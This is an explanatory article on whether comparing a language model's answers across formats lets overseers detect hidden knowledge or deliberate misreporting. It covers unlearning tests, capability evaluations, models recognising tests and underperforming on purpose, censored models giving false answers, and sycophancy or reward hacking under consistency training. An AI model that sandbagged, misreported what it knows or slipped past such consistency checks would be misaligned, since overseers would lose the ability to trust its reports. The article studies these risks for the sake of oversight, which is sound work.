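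*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) used this baseline for models that answer questions about images. It counted how often a model got a forgotten question wrong with the options in their original order but right in every variant, a pattern that could indicate hidden knowledge. In one test, unlearned models did this on 13% of the questions, while a model retrained without those questions did it on 26%. The study found no sign of hidden knowledge across its main tests. Retraining a large model for such a comparison usually takes too much compute. Asking the model to answer from the options alone takes less, but it is an incomplete check.

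The claim that a model lacks certain knowledge is more credible if the model fails on the same facts in several formats and still answers other questions well in each format. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting what an unlearned model reveals in each format, so that readers can see when it scores low on answering with a letter but high on written answers.

### What tests of dangerous capabilities can rule out

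Developers test for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, and these tests face the same problem even if nobody has tried to remove anything. The format limits the conclusion in both directions:

| Format | What success supports | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The model has relevant knowledge, if it beats an options-only baseline | The model may avoid the letter but use the knowledge in prose |
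| Open answer | The model can state the fact | It may be refusing, or the scorer may have missed a correct answer |
| Practical task | The model can do the task with the tools provided | It may know the individual steps, or succeed with more time or better tools |

Anthropic relies heavily on practical tasks to test cybersecurity ability. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on testing the model before release, lists results from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and tests based on OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox 147 browser. A model that produces a working exploit has shown an ability that no quiz could establish. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because it may result from the time limit or the tools rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

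Anthropic combines many biology and chemistry evaluations to judge its models against two thresholds. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but, "with some uncertainty", could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A few clear successes can support the first conclusion, that a capability is present, while the second, that one is absent, has to rest on failures. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic explains that this model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

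Weaknesses in expert-level work are better evidence than a low quiz score would be, because the threshold is about replacing an expert, not just knowing facts. A model could score well on a multiple-choice test like WMDP without being able to guide someone through the work, or score poorly and still give useful advice in prose.

Evaluators also have to make sure they are testing the model and not its safeguards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. A poor answer from the public product on one of those topics is therefore not evidence of what Fable 5 knows. One remedy is to test a version that rarely refuses, as Anthropic did when it ran a simulated influence campaign with a variant of Opus 5.5 that had reduced safety training.

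A model with reduced safety training may still fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test could underperform on purpose, in any format. Anthropic didn't rely on the negative finding alone and released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

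## What can an overseer infer when answers differ across formats?

An overseer can infer little from a single difference in answers between formats. The cause may be an error, missing information or misreporting by the model, but harmless format effects are often the likelier explanation because they are so common. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is true either, because a model can give the same false answer in every format. The comparison becomes more useful once the overseer knows how often the model's answers differ for harmless reasons.

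An overseer is a person or program that checks a model's work, often without knowing the right answers. If the model might underperform or mislead on purpose, comparing its answers across formats is an attractive check because it requires neither an answer key nor access to hidden states.

### The case for cross-examination

Comparing a model's answers across formats resembles questioning a witness several times. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) proposes that an answer is more credible if it stays the same when irrelevant context changes. On this argument, a model that knows an answer and reports it honestly will give it in every format. If the answers differ, the model must lack the knowledge, have made a mistake or have misreported what it knows.

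Earlier examples contradict the first premise. Gemma 3 4B chose the wrong tier of care largely because of the letters attached to the tiers, and commercial models gave conditional advice that matched none of the tiers exactly. We could keep the argument by calling these cases mistakes, but then a difference between answers would be poor evidence of dishonesty.

Wu and colleagues tested a related check that leaves the answer format alone. They put a neutral sentence before each question, such as a remark that artists can release an EP in any year before a question about which EP Rosalía released in 2019. They drew 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how far the answers shifted. The table shows how well three signals separated right from wrong answers, as an AUC averaged over 16 models:

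| Test | Stability when context changes | Agreement among repeated answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| MMLU statistics questions | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

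Stable answers were correct more often on every test, though only barely on the statistics questions. Changing the context added only 0.02 to 0.08 to what an evaluator could learn by repeating the same question. The tests measured only correctness, so they can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that knows it but misreports it.

### Writing an answer and checking it

Researchers have studied one pair of formats in particular, writing an answer and judging whether a given answer is right. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example in which ChatGPT answers "15" to "what is 7+8" and then "False" when asked whether 7+8=15.

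If this test only asked for correct answers, a model that approves everything would look perfectly consistent. Li and colleagues therefore sometimes asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer, which it should later reject, or had it choose between two answers in random order. With these changes, guessing gives a consistency score of 50%. GPT-4 averaged 75.8% over five tasks. It scored 95.3% on trivia questions but only 52.0% on a task where it had to follow a persona instead of a conflicting instruction.

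Even a perfectly rational agent would not treat writing and checking alike. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, use the question "What's an example of a noble gas?" Helium and oganesson are both correct, but anyone answering will say helium far more often. Let *p<sub>V</sub>* be the probability the agent gives to an answer being correct, and *s* the average probability of choosing that answer when the agent believes it is correct. The probability of writing it is then

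$$p_G = p_V\,s$$

If the agent is 99% sure of both gases, with *s* = 0.5 for helium and 0.001 for oganesson, it will write helium 500 times as often. To correct for this, Rodriguez and colleagues also ask for an *incorrect* answer. The probability of writing the same word in reply is

$$p_{G'} = (1-p_V)\,s'$$

where *s′* is the average probability of choosing it when the agent believes it is wrong. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

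$$\frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} = \frac{p_V}{1-p_V}\cdot\frac{s}{s'}$$

If *s* and *s′* are equal because both reflect how common the word is, the ratio is 99 for both gases, which matches the agent's equal confidence in them.

Real models' beliefs are less tidy, but similar corrections removed some of the apparent inconsistency without any training. On an instruction-following test with Gemma 2 9B, subtracting how probable a reply was without the question raised the correlation between writing and checking from 0.16 to 0.44. On a coding test with Gemma 4 31B, the same correction lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, while the correction based on asking for incorrect answers raised it to 0.39.

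An overseer therefore shouldn't be surprised if a model accepts an answer it never writes. Writing an answer and then rejecting it is more suspicious, but uncertainty alone can cause it. A model that gives Canberra a 60% chance and Sydney 40% may write "Sydney" and then reject it as probably wrong.

### How much a difference should raise suspicion

The effect of innocent differences is easy to calculate. Let π be the share of answers that a model knowingly misreports, *m* the share of those that differ across formats, and *i* the share of all other answers that differ. The probability that a differing answer is a misreport is

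$$P(\text{misreport} \mid \text{difference}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)\,i}$$

Suppose a model misreports 5% of its answers, and 80% of those misreports differ between formats. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are misreports, and 40 of these differ. If 38% of the other 950 also differ, 401 answers differ in total, and the probability that any one of them is a misreport is about 10%, up from 5% before the overseer compared formats. If only 10% of the other 950 differ, the total is 135 and the probability is about 30%.

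| Other answers that differ | Probability of a misreport if formats differ | Probability if formats agree |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 7% | 2.2% |
| 38% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.2% |

The 38% input comes from the test by Sharma and colleagues, where 38% of paired medical verdicts differed, with a confidence interval of 25% to 53%. Those cases were deliberately difficult, so the share may be lower for ordinary questions. The other inputs are invented.

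The 80% is the least certain input. A model that gives false answers consistently might differ across formats on only 20% of its misreports. If 38% of its other answers still differed, a difference would lower the probability of misreporting from 5% to 2.7%, and agreement would raise it to 6.4%. A difference is evidence of misreporting only if misreported answers change across formats more often than honest ones.

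There is some evidence that a model can give a false answer in its own words and still recognize it as false when asked to judge it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two open models whose developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. When answering in their own words, the models often gave false answers. When the researchers presented those answers as another model's work and asked the censored models to judge them, they identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

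Asking a model to confess to inaccuracies in its last reply worked less well. One model produced more false confessions, and the other confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. The successful check changed both the format and the apparent author, so the change in format may not fully explain its success. The researchers also left out replies for which their measures of truthfulness conflicted, which probably made the task easier. A model with a reason to protect a false answer could also give a false verdict on it.

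### When agreement misleads

A model's results can match across two formats because it is wrong in both. In the audio test by Huang and colleagues, about two in five of the clear matches between formats were failures in both, though the two wrong answers may have differed.

Identical wrong answers would most mislead an overseer who has no answer key. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, checking for agreement may therefore miss a growing share of their errors.

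One detector that Tan and colleagues tested measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores partly follow from the definition, since a detector that relies on variation will miss errors that never vary. It is more informative that classifiers trained on a model's hidden states also did worse on self-consistent errors.

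These answers all came from the same prompt, and they might have agreed less under a different one. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives an example of a multiple-choice question about a pregnant patient. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options were shuffled. The instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline each time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy. An overseer comparing answers across prompts would flag only the first model.

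On the Med-HALT benchmark, changing the prompt moved overall accuracy by less than half a point but changed the answers to more than half of the questions at least once. On TruthfulQA, more of the errors were consistent. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common methods for detecting false answers mainly detect inconsistency.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that an equivalent phrasing corrects from errors that recur under every phrasing, and treats the knowledge as accessible if any phrasing produces the right answer. But a lucky guess can look the same. A model that guesses blindly in five independent attempts at a true/false question will be right at least once 97% of the time.

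### Does training for agreement make answers truer?

Developers can train a model to give consistent answers, but the training may remove disagreements without correcting the errors behind them. Li and colleagues collected a model's answers and its judgments of whether those answers were correct, kept only the pairs that agreed, and trained the model on them. They did not check the pairs against known correct answers, so the method could also reinforce wrong answers that the model had judged correct.

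On trivia questions, three rounds of this training raised the consistency of Alpaca 30B, an early open model, from 79.9% to 96.4%. The accuracy of its written answers rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%, so most of the errors remained. Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, gave 68.4% accuracy but lowered consistency to 74.8%. On the persona task, however, consistency rose from 49% to 98% and the quality score for written answers rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Agreement is therefore a useful filter on tasks where it favours good answers.

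Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to rank answers the same way when writing them and when checking them, using the frequency correction and some correct labels. This usually improved both agreement and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. But for Qwen3.5 9B on the coding test, ordinary training on correct examples ranked answers better (an AUC of 0.94, against 0.89) despite producing less agreement (a correlation of 0.56, against 0.69). The researchers scored fixed sets of candidate answers, so they didn't show that the models' own first answers improved.

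A different approach is to train a model on correct answers in several formats. Liu and colleagues did this with GLM4 9B, calling their version FormatMix. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of three paraphrases correctly.

| Training | Solved in all four formats | Solved in at least one | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 76.7% | 47.7% | 26.6% |
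| Every item in four formats | 19.6% | 92.2% | 52.7% | 34.2% |
| A random 30% of items in four formats | 17.0% | 90.4% | 51.6% | 30.7% |
| More multiple choice only | 12.1% | 81.6% | 53.2% | 26.6% |

The last two rows used the same number of training examples, so the variety of formats must have produced the difference. The model also gave more correct open answers, so this training made its answers to questions of this kind more accurate. On BIG-Bench Hard, an outside test, training on every item in four formats improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the format. The third column is also less impressive than it looks, because blind guessing would answer about half of the true/false versions correctly.

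The model may have become more consistent only because it became more accurate. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) addresses this problem for answers in different languages by measuring consistency separately for pairs in which both, one or neither of the answers is correct. The published FormatMix totals allow only a rough check. Of the questions the model solved as fill-in-the-blank, it solved 49% in all four formats before the full training and 60% afterwards. True/false accuracy rose by a similar proportion, from 63% to 77%, so better accuracy could explain the whole increase in consistency.

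Training on only one format can have very different effects. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, tested medical models on multiple choice, short answers and ranked lists of possible answers. All the models in this table started from Qwen2.5 7B:

| Training | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
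| AlphaMed: rewards for correct letters | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| The researchers' model: rewards for correct letters | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Imitating multiple-choice answers | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Imitating ranked lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because not every multiple-choice question could be converted to an open one. A ranked list also counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in it, and the model that imitated multiple-choice answers produced lists averaging 142 items. But the differences between models within a column are large. Training on multiple choice carried over to short answers in two models but not in AlphaMed.

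The model that imitated ranked lists kept producing lists when asked for something else, so the scoring program often couldn't extract an answer. AlphaMed's short-answer score rose from 9.5% to 24.5% when the prompt asked it to reason first, so the low score doesn't mean it had lost the knowledge. An overseer who compared its letter answers with its short answers would find many differences but no sign of dishonesty.

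In the earlier example, training could make the check better or useless. If training reduces how often answers differ from 38% to 10% when the model isn't misreporting, but leaves the rate at 80% when it is, a difference raises the probability of misreporting to 30% instead of 10%. If training also reduces the rate to 10% when the model is misreporting, the probability stays at 5% whether or not the answers differ.

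Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent across related prompts, partly because this would make their behaviour more predictable and easier to audit. They warn that a model could become so cautious that it never contradicts itself, or rigid where it should respond to context. They therefore recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers.

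The effect of consistency training can also depend on which fault the model already has. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports tests of seven such methods on models with known faults. The training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of comparisons and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, in 63%. But it reduced sycophancy in only 25% and tended to make it worse. These results are a reason not to treat consistency as a substitute for honesty. If a developer trains a model to give the same answer across formats, the overseer could keep one format out of the training and use it for checks, although the agreement may carry over to that format too.

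### How to make a sound comparison

The first step is to write matched items, which are versions of a question that have the same answer in each format. Liu and colleagues had language models screen and review every rewritten question, but human annotators still gave the rewrites an average score of 91.7% for preserving the answer, so about one in twelve may have had a different answer. The overseer should have people check a sample and remove questions that depend on seeing the options.

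Each answer should come from a fresh conversation. If the model can see its earlier answer, it may repeat that answer to stay consistent, or change it because the second question sounds like a challenge.

The overseer then needs repeated samples in every format to measure ordinary noise. Let *p<sub>A</sub>(a)* and *p<sub>B</sub>(a)* be the probabilities of answer *a* in formats A and B. Two answers from different formats differ with probability

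$$D_{AB} = 1 - \sum_a p_A(a)\,p_B(a)$$

while two answers from format A differ with probability

$$D_{AA} = 1 - \sum_a p_A(a)^2$$

The difference beyond ordinary noise is

$$E = D_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{AA} + D_{BB}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl(p_A(a)-p_B(a)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose the model with the swollen-calf case chooses C 70% of the time and D 30% in the letter format, and its prose matches C 40% of the time and D 60%. One answer from each format will differ 54% of the time. But two letter answers will differ 42% of the time and two prose answers 48%, an average of 45%, so noise accounts for 45 of the 54 points and the format for only 9. When estimating *D<sub>AA</sub>* from a sample, the overseer must not compare an answer with itself, because that would understate the noise. Wu and colleagues' 30 answers per condition are a reasonable starting point, although small effects will need more.

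To find the cause of the remaining difference, the overseer can use a crossed design, as Huang did for yes/no bias. It should separately vary whether the options are visible, their order and labels, whether the model may reason first, and the required form of the reply. Testing several paraphrases of each version will show whether the effect comes from the format or from one wording. Repeating one prompt more times can't replace testing a wider range of prompts, as in Hung's study of preferences.

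Scoring should also be the same across formats where possible. For example, one judge could sort both letter answers and prose answers into the same categories, including "unclear" for replies that don't fit the others. People should review a sample from each format, because the same judge can still be more lenient towards prose.

Finally, the overseer needs a baseline for how often each model's answers differ across formats on questions of similar subject and difficulty that give it no apparent reason to mislead. If the answers differ on 30 of 300 such questions, the estimated rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. In the earlier example, that margin alone means the probability of misreporting when answers differ could be anywhere from 24% to 39%. The overseer needs a new baseline whenever the model, its training or its system prompt changes.

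The baseline supplies only *i* in the formula. To estimate *m*, the overseer needs either known cases of misreporting, such as the censored answers that Casademunt and colleagues studied, or a copy of the model trained to mislead on selected questions. Misreporting from either source may differ from that of a model that conceals something for its own reasons, so *m* will remain the weakest part of the estimate.

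A difference well above the baseline is a reason to check the answer against an outside source. If no source is available, another model can help. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. A random sample of the answers that agree is also worth checking this way, since comparing formats won't reveal errors that appear in all of them.
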